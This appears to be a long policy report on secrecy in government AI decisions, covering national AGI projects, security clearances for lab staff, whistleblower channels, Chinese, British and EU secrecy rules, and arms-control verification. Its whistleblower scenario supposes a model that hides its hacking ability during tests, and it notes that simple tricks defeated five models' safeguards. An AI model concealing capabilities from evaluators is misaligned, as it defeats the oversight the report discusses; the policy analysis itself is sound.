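*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued against an AGI Manhattan Project. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote it with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They thought that China would try to stop the United States from gaining permanent superiority, and that it could hack the project, sabotage its data centres or even attack them. Schmidt chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had recommended Manhattan-style programmes two months earlier.

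Harris and Harris agree that rivals would try to sabotage a national project, but they expect rivals to do the same to private companies that get close to superintelligence. They consider the race already under way. If they are right, a government project wouldn't create the danger of sabotage, though it could make American intentions look more threatening. Secrecy would add to that problem, because Chinese officials could see a data centre in satellite images but would have to guess its purpose.

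Part of the work could be more open. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a separate team, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, to develop ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI. The team might study how to detect a hidden training run from its electricity use. It wouldn't need access to the most sensitive models, so it could work with other countries and employ people with lower clearances.

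Ball raised a more basic objection to the US-China commission's plan in Hyperdimensional. He found no other mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project in the commission's nearly 800-page report, and no argument for the idea. He asked whether AGI would resemble a nuclear bomb or be more like electricity, which every army needs but nobody would develop in a single secret programme. He also asked who would choose between the labs' technical approaches, whether their foreign researchers could take part, and whether the military would let the public use the result.

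When Ball wrote in November 2024, he expected the next large models to disappoint people. Models such as Mythos have since made that expectation look mistaken, but they have also made his unanswered questions more urgent, because a government that took over this work would have to answer them quickly.

A state may not need its own project to stay ahead in AI. The US government can already buy frontier models for its military and intelligence agencies, examine some models before release and restrict exports. It could also demand better security at the labs or use priority orders to get more computing power. Harris and Harris say that many of their own security recommendations would be worth carrying out even without a national project. Relying on these powers instead of a national project keeps several developers in business, so researchers can change employers and compare models. But officials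 can keep contracts and release decisions secret under this approach too.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a different way to spread control, which is to let people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies developing AGI, within rules set by the host government. More countries would then benefit if the technology succeeded, and they might have less reason to attack it. Companies with public shareholders also have to publish accounts and disclose important business risks. But shareholders wouldn't necessarily see a classified safety test, and people too poor to invest would have no vote.

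### Could a public project be more answerable than a company?

Private AI development isn't very accountable either. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the purpose of the company's board was "to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. Researchers at several labs complained that their employers filtered communication with the government through policy teams and wouldn't let technical staff speak to officials directly. A chief executive who wants to train a dangerous model may not need permission from anyone outside the company.

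Existing oversight bodies could demand answers from a public project. An inspector general can obtain agency records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without sensitive material within 60 days. Congress's auditors could track the project's spending, as they did with the programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks these bodies lack the expertise to judge AI safety by themselves, so she would add specialists.

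Harris and Harris see public oversight as an advantage over China. They argue that if countries have to choose whose superintelligence to trust, the United States should commit to as much transparency as it can. That conflicts with their advice to hold important information closely, but officials could partly reconcile the two by keeping designs secret while publishing the project's cost, its leaders' names, the rules for stopping and how many times the board had said no.

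A government project could be more answerable than a private lab, but only if the law gave outsiders real access. Transferring a lab's work to the government wouldn't by itself provide that access, and would remove some of the checks that competitors, customers and departing employees now provide. Congress's power to insist on access would be greatest before it approved the first large sum of money. The US-China commission asked Congress to approve the money and contracting powers but didn't propose making access a condition.

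## What would security clearances for AI lab staff change?

A government that decides which of an AI lab's employees may handle secrets can gain influence over the lab without taking it over. Clearances would let officials share intelligence with the engineers who understand frontier models, and might make those models harder to steal. They would also let the executive branch cut people off from part of their work and limit what those people could publish for the rest of their lives.

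### How someone gets a clearance

A federal agency has to sponsor a person for a clearance, for work that requires classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). People can't apply on their own. An AI company with a government contract would tell the agency which employees needed access, and the agency would decide whether to start the process. If staff handled classified information at the company's own offices, the offices would need a separate facility clearance. A company with no classified work can't get its staff cleared just because its models are valuable.

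Applicants fill in a questionnaire about subjects such as their foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police records. Investigators check the answers, and an official called an adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that adjudicators consider the "whole person", so an old debt or past drug use doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Dual citizenship doesn't either, and there is no blacklist of countries. Current marijuana use generally disqualifies applicants, even in states where it is legal, such as California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters.

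The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, conducts about 95 percent of background investigations. It also makes 85 percent of clearance decisions, according to a DCSA fact sheet (2025).

Contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, ClearanceJobs reported in 2026. In Top Secret cases, investigators take 97 days to gather the evidence and adjudicators take 126 days to decide. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a lower government-wide figure of about 148 days for the highest-risk posts, but this excludes the slowest tenth of cases. Government-wide averages are also a poor guide for company staff because they include many military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security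 clearance process* (2026).

Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years, but they now rely on continuous vetting, which includes automated searches of official records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has about 984,000 industry enrolments in this system. Company representatives have complained that an unresolved alert can keep an employee from moving to a new project, with no reliable date for a decision.

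Normally, only US citizens can hold a clearance. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access if it has compelling reasons and investigators can examine the person's previous ten years. But the executive order that allows this exception also bars access to any secret that the government would not release to the person's own country, so a Chinese researcher would probably see very little.

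### Vetting without a clearance

Companies can check their staff without giving them access to government secrets. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes matching the checks to the harm an employee could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for hacking or weapons abilities, would also answer questions about their travel, contacts and finances in certain countries. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards.

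The proposal borrows from export controls, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Chipmakers and defence companies have managed this for decades with written plans for who may see what. AI companies would have to adapt this approach because a model can produce controlled information on request. Just Security recommends that they record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, rather than which files employees open, which is what other industries track.

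California law makes some of these checks difficult. An employer that pays an outside firm for an investigative report must tell the job candidate, get written permission, and let the candidate ask for a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies can't properly check for foreign influence under those conditions.

The federal government could help without exposing intelligence sources by keeping the sensitive evidence and giving the company only a recommendation. But an engineer could lose access to a model, and possibly a job, because of a mistaken report that neither the engineer nor the employer could read. Clearance applicants can at least appeal within the agency. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the state rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs, but employees would still need a way to correct errors.

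### What the government has offered and considered

NSPM-11 directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies by 3 October 2026. These partnerships could include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and strengthening data centre security. The memorandum doesn't require lab staff to hold clearances, and companies can decline to take part.

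The memorandum also directed the government's personnel director to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a group of outside experts who would help when needed. It doesn't specify whether the experts would be cleared in advance, which would largely determine how useful they were in an emergency.

The Institute for Law & AI explained in a 2025 report, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, that if someone stole a frontier model or used one to attack the power grid, most of the people able to diagnose the problem would work outside government. Even the faster ways to hire them routinely take three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence often takes a year or more. The institute recommends a reserve whose members get their clearances beforehand, train together and keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them. Many of these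 experts own shares in AI companies, so the government would also have to deal with conflicts of interest.

Interim clearances can save several months, but experts told the institute that some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use. Agency heads can already share classified information with people who aren't eligible for it if this is needed to respond to an imminent threat. That would help if officials already knew whom to call, but it would be less suitable for weeks of routine model testing.

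Contracts are another way to bring in company engineers. OpenAI said in early 2026 that cleared engineers and safety researchers would be involved in its work on the Pentagon's classified networks. Contractors can advise officials but can't make decisions reserved for the government. The institute warns that an agency needs its own experts to judge the advice. Without them, officials might approve whatever the company's engineers recommended.

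Officials also discussed barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, according to press reports that Just Security cites, but companies objected and Executive Order 14409 did not include the ban. The June export-control order then briefly had the same effect at Anthropic for two models.

### Who would be shut out

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

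These figures don't show how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. Some of the 70 percent are Americans who studied abroad, and others have become citizens. The labs don't publish numbers for their own staff. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 workers approved for H-1B visas, a common work permit for skilled foreigners, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count excludes green card holders and people on other visas.

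The effect would depend on how many jobs required a clearance. If only a lab's security chief and a few testers needed one, the lab could probably fill those jobs with citizens. If everyone who worked on an unreleased model needed one, the lab would lose some of its best researchers, and competitors in other countries would want to hire them.

Clearing even a small group of staff could cause problems. Intelligence officials might tell a cleared manager that a foreign government had found a way around a model's safeguards. If the engineer who built those safeguards was Canadian and had no clearance, the manager might have to ask for a fix without explaining what was wrong.

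### What clearances could improve

AI companies are attractive targets for spies. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. The engineer is a Saudi national with a green card who had lived in the United States for more than a decade.

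A clearance investigation wouldn't have covered this engineer, who wasn't a citizen. Checks designed for foreign staff might have been more useful, although the public evidence doesn't show what they would have found. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had proposed a faster path to citizenship for foreign AI workers. That would make more of them eligible for clearances, but officials would still have to decide which of them to trust.

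Continuing checks may catch more than a single investigation at the start. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, secretly took a senior role at a Chinese company while still at Google. Regular questions about outside jobs and travel might have exposed this earlier. But people with clearances also steal secrets, as Edward Snowden did with a Top Secret clearance. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who posted classified documents in an online chat group, had one too. Limiting who can copy a model's weights and recording every attempt would protect against untrustworthy employees who passed the investigation.

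The case for clearances is stronger when the government has a warning to pass on. An intelligence agency might learn which lab a foreign service was trying to infiltrate, but be unable to tell the lab without revealing its source. A cleared security chief could hear the details and act on them. Agencies can also write a version of the warning without the secret parts, which the chief could share with everyone else at the lab.

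Clearances would also let officials consult people who understand the models. An NSA official puzzled by a test result could ask the engineer who trained the model whether the test was faulty.

### The power to take a clearance away

The executive grants clearances and can withdraw them, and outsiders can do little about its decisions. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine base in Washington State, citing his criminal convictions and past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board handling federal workers' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgment about Egan was correct.

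The justices reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that deciding whom to trust with secrets means predicting what a person might do. An agency shouldn't have to wait for proof before it revokes a suspected spy's clearance, but the same reasoning also protects bad decisions. People who lose a clearance can appeal to a board or an administrative judge, usually within the same agency, and courts generally won't review the outcome. Courts have sometimes heard claims that an agency violated the Constitution, though how much they can review is unsettled.

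The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance partly because of advice he gave the government. He had run Los Alamos during the war and later chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past associations with communists.

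The hearing was unfair. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances and couldn't see some of the documents used against him, while the FBI listened to his conversations with them. The AEC revoked his clearance by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, about a day before it would have expired. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

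Oppenheimer had also admitted lying to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, so the commission had a real security question to consider. The case is relevant to AI partly because officials who disliked a researcher's warning about a new model could also find a plausible reason to investigate that researcher. Many researchers have foreign friends, unusual politics or an embarrassing episode in their past.

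Presidents can also act more openly. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind reports about Hunter Biden's laptop. In April he signed a memorandum revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected Trump's claims that the 2020 election was stolen. It also suspended clearances at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

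In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising or misusing intelligence. One was Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

Some targets won in court. District judges struck down orders against several law firms that included suspending their lawyers' clearances, and in December 2025 a judge blocked the revocation of whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance. But Trump had announced these measures publicly and singled out his opponents, which gave the judges evidence of his motives. An AI researcher whose clearance lapsed after a routine-looking finding of "foreign influence" would have a much weaker case.

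The SentinelOne order is the closest precedent for an AI lab. If Anthropic had depended on cleared staff during its dispute with the Pentagon, the government could have suspended their clearances on top of designating the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic already sees a similar danger for employees who aren't citizens. In an October 2026 filing with the financial regulator, it warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman.

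### Secrets for life

Cleared people sign a nondisclosure agreement that remains in force after they leave the job, unless the government releases them in writing. If they aren't sure whether something is classified, they have to ask before disclosing it. Those with access to compartmented intelligence must also submit any writing related to it, including fiction, for government review before publication.

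The government can enforce these duties even when a book reveals no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published an account of the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take his profits from the book because he had broken his agreement.

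Prepublication review would be a serious burden for AI researchers, who often publish within weeks of finishing an experiment. A researcher who had seen classified results about models hiding their abilities might later want to write about the same behaviour in an open model. They would have to work out which ideas came from the secret tests and perhaps wait for officials to approve the paper, while a competitor without a clearance could publish the same finding immediately. Approval helps protect researchers from accusations of leaking, but some might still avoid the subject. If they did, those who had seen the government's evidence would contribute least to the public debate about it.

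### Whom could a worried researcher tell?

A safety researcher discovers that a model hides its hacking ability during tests. The company plans to release the model in a month, and her manager dismisses the problem.

If a lab employee has no clearance and finds a flaw through the company's own tests, the finding is confidential but not classified. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Federal law also protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. The employee has less protection if she goes to the press.

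If she has a clearance and found the flaw while helping the NSA with its classified benchmark, the details are probably classified. The table compares her options.

| Whom she wants to tell | No clearance, company test | Clearance, classified test |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who trained the model | Yes, if company rules allow it | Only if the engineer is cleared and needs to know |
| Her own lawyer | Yes, in confidence | Only the unclassified facts, unless the government clears the lawyer |
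| CAISI | Yes, with legal protection in some cases | Only staff who are cleared and need to know |
| An inspector general | Yes, though a private company may be outside the inspector's authority | Yes, through a secure channel |
| Congress | Secrecy law doesn't stop her, though the company may object | The intelligence committees, normally after she has gone to an inspector general |
| A researcher at a rival lab | Only if the company agrees | Only if the government agrees |
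| A journalist | The company could dismiss or sue her | She could go to prison |

The inspector general is therefore her most important contact in the classified case. Under a 1998 law, employees of intelligence contractors can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, she can go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the inspector general and follow instructions on how to contact them securely.

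Her complaint might not qualify as an urgent concern, which has to involve a serious problem with an intelligence activity and, by law, excludes differences of opinion about policy. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Government lawyers could argue the same about a flaw in a commercial model, or treat her objection to the release date as a policy disagreement.

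Agencies may not revoke a clearance to punish someone for a lawful report. If the NSA did so anyway, that person could appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend that the agency change its decision. The person would probably be unable to do their job in the meantime.

A clearance doesn't make everything she knows secret. If she found the same flaw again in an ordinary company test, without relying on anything she had learned from the NSA, she could generally report that result as an uncleared colleague would. She might have trouble proving that she hadn't relied on classified information. Companies could make this easier by giving the classified work to a small team and having other safety researchers, without clearances, test the same models independently.

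## Do other governments decide about AI in the same way?

China, the United Kingdom and the European Union also make some decisions about AI out of public view, but their rules differ from the American ones and from each other's. China's secrecy law is the broadest of the three, and its legislature is the least able to check how officials use it. The UK and the EU are more open about how they deal with frontier models, except where military or intelligence work is involved.

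### China's secrecy law

China revised its state secrets law in February 2024, and the new version took effect that May. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers science, technology, economic development and major policy decisions as well as defence and diplomacy. A political party's secrets also count as state secrets if a leak could harm national security or interests.

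The Communist Party leads China's state secrets system. According to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a Party group under the top leadership determines what counts as a state secret and who may disclose it. Heads of agencies and people they appoint then classify individual items. According to the text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), the national or provincial secrecy department decides whether leaked information was secret when investigators need to know. American judges, by contrast, can rule that officials classified a document improperly.

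The law sets some limits on secrecy. Agencies must review their secrets every year, and secrecy normally lasts at most 30 years, or 10 years at the lowest level of classification. The detailed rules on what is secret must be necessary and reasonable, but officials have to publish them only "within a relevant range", so the public may be unable to read them.

The revised law also protects "work secrets". These are things an agency produces or learns in its work that aren't state secrets but would have some adverse effect if they leaked. A 2023 draft required the harm to affect the agency's work, national security or the public interest. The final text dropped this requirement and left the details to separate rules. An official's notes on a meeting with an AI company might count as work secrets even if they contained nothing dangerous.

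Geotechnopolit's *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that foreign observers have overreacted to the law's new provision on work secrets. China's civil servants already had to protect such secrets under a 2005 law, and the US government has a similar category, controlled unclassified information. The comparison is reasonable, but in the US Protect Democracy could at least sue for the White House's unpublished AI framework and get a list of what officials were withholding. Geotechnopolit accepts that the new provision is ambiguous and could make Chinese policy harder for businesses to follow.

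### Who makes China's AI policy

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, announced in March 2023, is the top body for science and technology policy, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich 2024) calls it "new and secretive". The science ministry has also become harder to follow. MERICS's *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China's progress harder to decipher* describes several changes, including the ministry's renaming of its Department of Basic Research to "Department I".

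China makes some of its AI policy public. The government published its 2023 rules for generative AI services, and the internet regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the requirements a Chinese chatbot must meet before public release, but much less about what the leadership wants from the most advanced models or how the army uses them.

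### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

China's state secrets law lets officials stop AI researchers from going abroad if their jobs involve handling secrets. These researchers need approval to leave the country, and for a period after they leave the job, they face limits on travel and new employment.

The second power comes from a State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026. It lets officials bar citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) note that the regulation sets no fixed term for this ban, and they read it as requiring an actual violation, so a person's job or employer isn't enough. Officials must normally explain the ban in writing and say how to challenge it. But they needn't tell the person anything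 if doing so could affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). In that case, a researcher could stay unaware of the ban until they tried to leave from an airport.

In May 2026, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that leading AI staff at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify this (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg's sources said that officials had extended the limits to the spouses and children of some executives. It was unclear how many families this affected, according to a Chinese-language summary (黃, *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, 2026).

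The published regulation doesn't explain these reports, because it applies to people who have broken a rule. Officials may have treated the researchers as holders of state secrets or given the companies informal instructions. Neither the government's criteria nor a list of the people affected is public. If the reports are accurate, China has imposed a requirement on some of its best-known engineers without publishing the rule behind it.

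### What China's legislature can do

The full National People's Congress is fairly called a rubber stamp, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*. Its Standing Committee of about 170 members is more active, passing most national laws and routinely overseeing other state bodies. *China's State Organizational Structure*, by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, also found that the legislature had gained some influence since the early 1990s.

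The legislature is still not an independent check. It works under the leadership of the same Party that controls the secrets, and the secrecy law doesn't give its members a right to see them. The Standing Committee might hear privately about an important AI decision, but it has no opposition party to press for answers, and a member who objected couldn't count on help from a free press or an independent court. Outsiders can't tell how much the committee has learned about frontier AI.

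### What Britain's AI Security Institute publishes

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime. RUSI sees the new name as part of a wider move from "safety" towards "security", but the institute began in a civilian department and still publishes research. It can't block a model's release, and developers choose whether to let it test their models.

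The institute has released evaluation software that other researchers can use, and in late 2024 it published joint reports with its American counterpart on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was less open in May 2024, when it published tests of five models but identified them only by colour. Simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five, but readers choosing between the models couldn't tell which had done worst.

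In an early description of its approach, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers couldn't prepare their models for the tests. It also planned to withhold commercial and national security information. These are weaker reasons for not naming a released model, although a company that expected bad publicity might stop cooperating. Because companies give access voluntarily, the institute has to consider that risk each time it publishes.

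The public can request the institute's records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. But the Act doesn't cover the intelligence agencies, and it exempts information that they supplied or that relates to them, even if releasing it would be in the public interest. If the institute examined a model with help from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, that exemption could cover much of the result.

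### Parliament's intelligence committee

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Its nine members come from both chambers and can read classified material, so they can ask how a spy agency uses AI. Under a 2013 law, they normally can't investigate an ongoing operation, and ministers can withhold some sensitive information. The prime minister nominates the members, after consulting the leader of the opposition, and can remove passages from their reports on national security grounds.

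The prime minister can also affect when the public reads a report. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He didn't clear it before that December's election, and it came out in July 2020.

The intelligence committee has complained that the government moves security work into ordinary departments without extending the committee's remit to cover it. Ministers replied that each department already has its own parliamentary committee. The intelligence committee objected in its 2023 report on China that those committees can't routinely see classified information. The same gap could affect the AI Security Institute. The science committee can question the institute's leaders in public, but it may not be able to read a classified test. The intelligence committee could handle the test safely, but only if the institute's work fell within its remit.

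The committee has also struggled to get attention and staff. In its 2022–2023 annual report, it complained that it hadn't met a prime minister since December 2014. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned that it lacked the resources to do its job. He also wanted its office moved out of the Cabinet Office, because the committee oversees part of that department. These problems resemble those of the American committees, but British members have even less power over spending.

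### Europe's public rules and their exemptions

The EU's AI Act has a published threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission must publish a list of the models it places in this category. The United States keeps both its threshold and its list secret.

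Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since an efficiently trained model could be good at hacking and still fall below the threshold. But officials can publish the threshold without helping anyone cheat on a test. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with similar capabilities.

The EU's AI Act keeps some information from the public. Officials must protect trade secrets, and police forces register some high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and that labs are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is their regulator.

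The larger gap in the EU AI Act is its exemption for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. An intelligence agency could use a model to sort intercepted messages without following the Act, but police would have to follow it if they used the same model to assess suspects in ordinary crimes. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the European Parliament has little power to find out what a national spy agency does with AI.

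The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. That condition is useful as a principle, but it doesn't require governments to report anything to their parliaments.

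Neither the German nor the French parliament can use the EU's AI Act to get an answer about a secret military model, so oversight of secret uses of AI depends on national law. Germany's parliamentary control panel can demand files and question intelligence staff, while French law does not let its French equivalent examine operations in progress.

| | What is secret | Who decides | What legislators can learn |
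|---|---|---|---|
| China | Whatever Party and state bodies classify, plus work secrets | Party leaders and government agencies | What the leadership chooses to share |
| United Kingdom | Some test methods and results, and intelligence uses | Ministers and agencies; developers decide whether to provide access | The science committee sees public work; the intelligence committee can see some secrets |
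| European Union | Trade secrets, some police systems, and whatever member states classify | The Commission for civilian models; national governments for military and intelligence uses | The European Parliament can question the Commission; access to national secrets varies |

### Does rivalry make secrecy spread?

Americans who want to close off AI research often cite China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, argues for moving researchers to a secure site partly because of the danger of Chinese theft. Bloomberg's sources said China's travel limits were meant to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) connects the new border rules to competition over AI and mentions that Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus in April.

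Secrecy could also increase suspicion. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute predicted in 2023 that more opaque policymaking in Beijing would "feed US suspicions" about Chinese research, according to the South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China's new science and tech body a sign of secrecy*. American officials who can't see a Chinese programme might assume the worst and hide more of their own work, which would give Chinese officials a reason to do the same.

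This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. These examples show governments protecting technology from a rival, not hiding a programme because the rival has hidden one. Thomas was making a prediction, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. China also had its own strong reasons for secrecy. Its first state secrets law dates from 1988, and Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that officials had held the passports of academics and state-company executives for years. The US government defended its June restrictions on Anthropic mainly by citing the models' capabilities and a suspected flaw in their safeguards.

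Competition can also encourage companies to release their models openly, even if their government is very secretive about policy. Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their models, which helps them win foreign users. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and argues that American restrictions could send more countries to Chinese developers.

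American secrecy may have a clearer effect on allies. RUSI argues that the Anthropic order strengthened the case for "sovereign" AI, meaning models that a country can build and run without depending on foreigners. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plan to help design a sovereign model. All three are defence contractors, so military secrecy rules could cover some of that work.

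### How much openness would an agreement need?

Rivals that want to limit AI development need a way to check each other's compliance. Nuclear treaties have allowed such checks without full disclosure. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange data on their missiles and to allow up to 18 inspections a year, but neither had to hand over its warhead designs. An AI agreement might similarly let inspectors count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use without letting them copy a model.

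Even limited inspections can be risky. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often fail to agree because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal military weaknesses. In AI, an inspector who learned how a lab trained its model could help a rival catch up. Nobody has yet shown that two hostile states can verify limits on frontier AI without exposing such information.

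Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November 2026. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek it. The compact would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and human oversight, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Governments still have to negotiate the terms. A duty to publish serious incidents would help legislators and outside researchers, but they might not benefit if governments only had to be told confidentially.

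Rival governments can share secrets with each other that they keep from their own people. John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that during arms talks with the United States around 1970, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. Under an AI treaty, a foreign inspector could similarly know more about a country's data centres than most members of its legislature do.

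## Does secrecy make decisions better or worse?

Secrecy keeps information from adversaries who would misuse it, but also from people who could spot an official mistake. Both effects are hard to measure because governments hold most of the evidence.

### What secrecy protects

A company that knows exactly how the government will test its product can build the product to pass. US emissions tests followed a published driving pattern, so Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised the pattern and fully controlled pollution only during a test. Keeping the test tasks secret would make it much harder for an AI developer to cheat in the same way. But outside researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads and finding far more pollution than the official tests had, so a secret government test works best if other people can run their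 own.

Model weights need protection too, partly because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to attack the weights. They also described five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that transparency alone can't manage this danger. He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to make labs disclose their safety evaluations. Arnold supports disclosure and has written extensively about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, but he argues that publishing safety reports doesn't stop spies. He cites Gladstone AI's findings that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and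 that hackers can work out a small model's design from the electricity its hardware uses.

Arnold would leave low-risk models largely alone. Developers of intermediate models would publish safety evaluations but keep weights and new algorithms secret. The riskiest models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets, and staff working on them would need clearances. A White House task force of lab executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between these risk levels.

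Arnold makes a good case for guarding the models, but much of that can be done without hiding government decisions. A lab can limit who may copy its weights while officials publish the rule they use to judge its models. RAND published its whole list of recommended protections. He also doesn't explain how anyone outside the top tier could dispute a decision to put a model in it.

Some official information is dangerous to reveal at any level of detail. The Moynihan Commission, which Congress created in the 1990s to study government secrecy, criticised the secrecy system but accepted that governments need secrecy to achieve surprise in war, conduct delicate negotiations such as those before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China, and protect informants. When the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed Soviet informants, the Soviet Union executed several of them.

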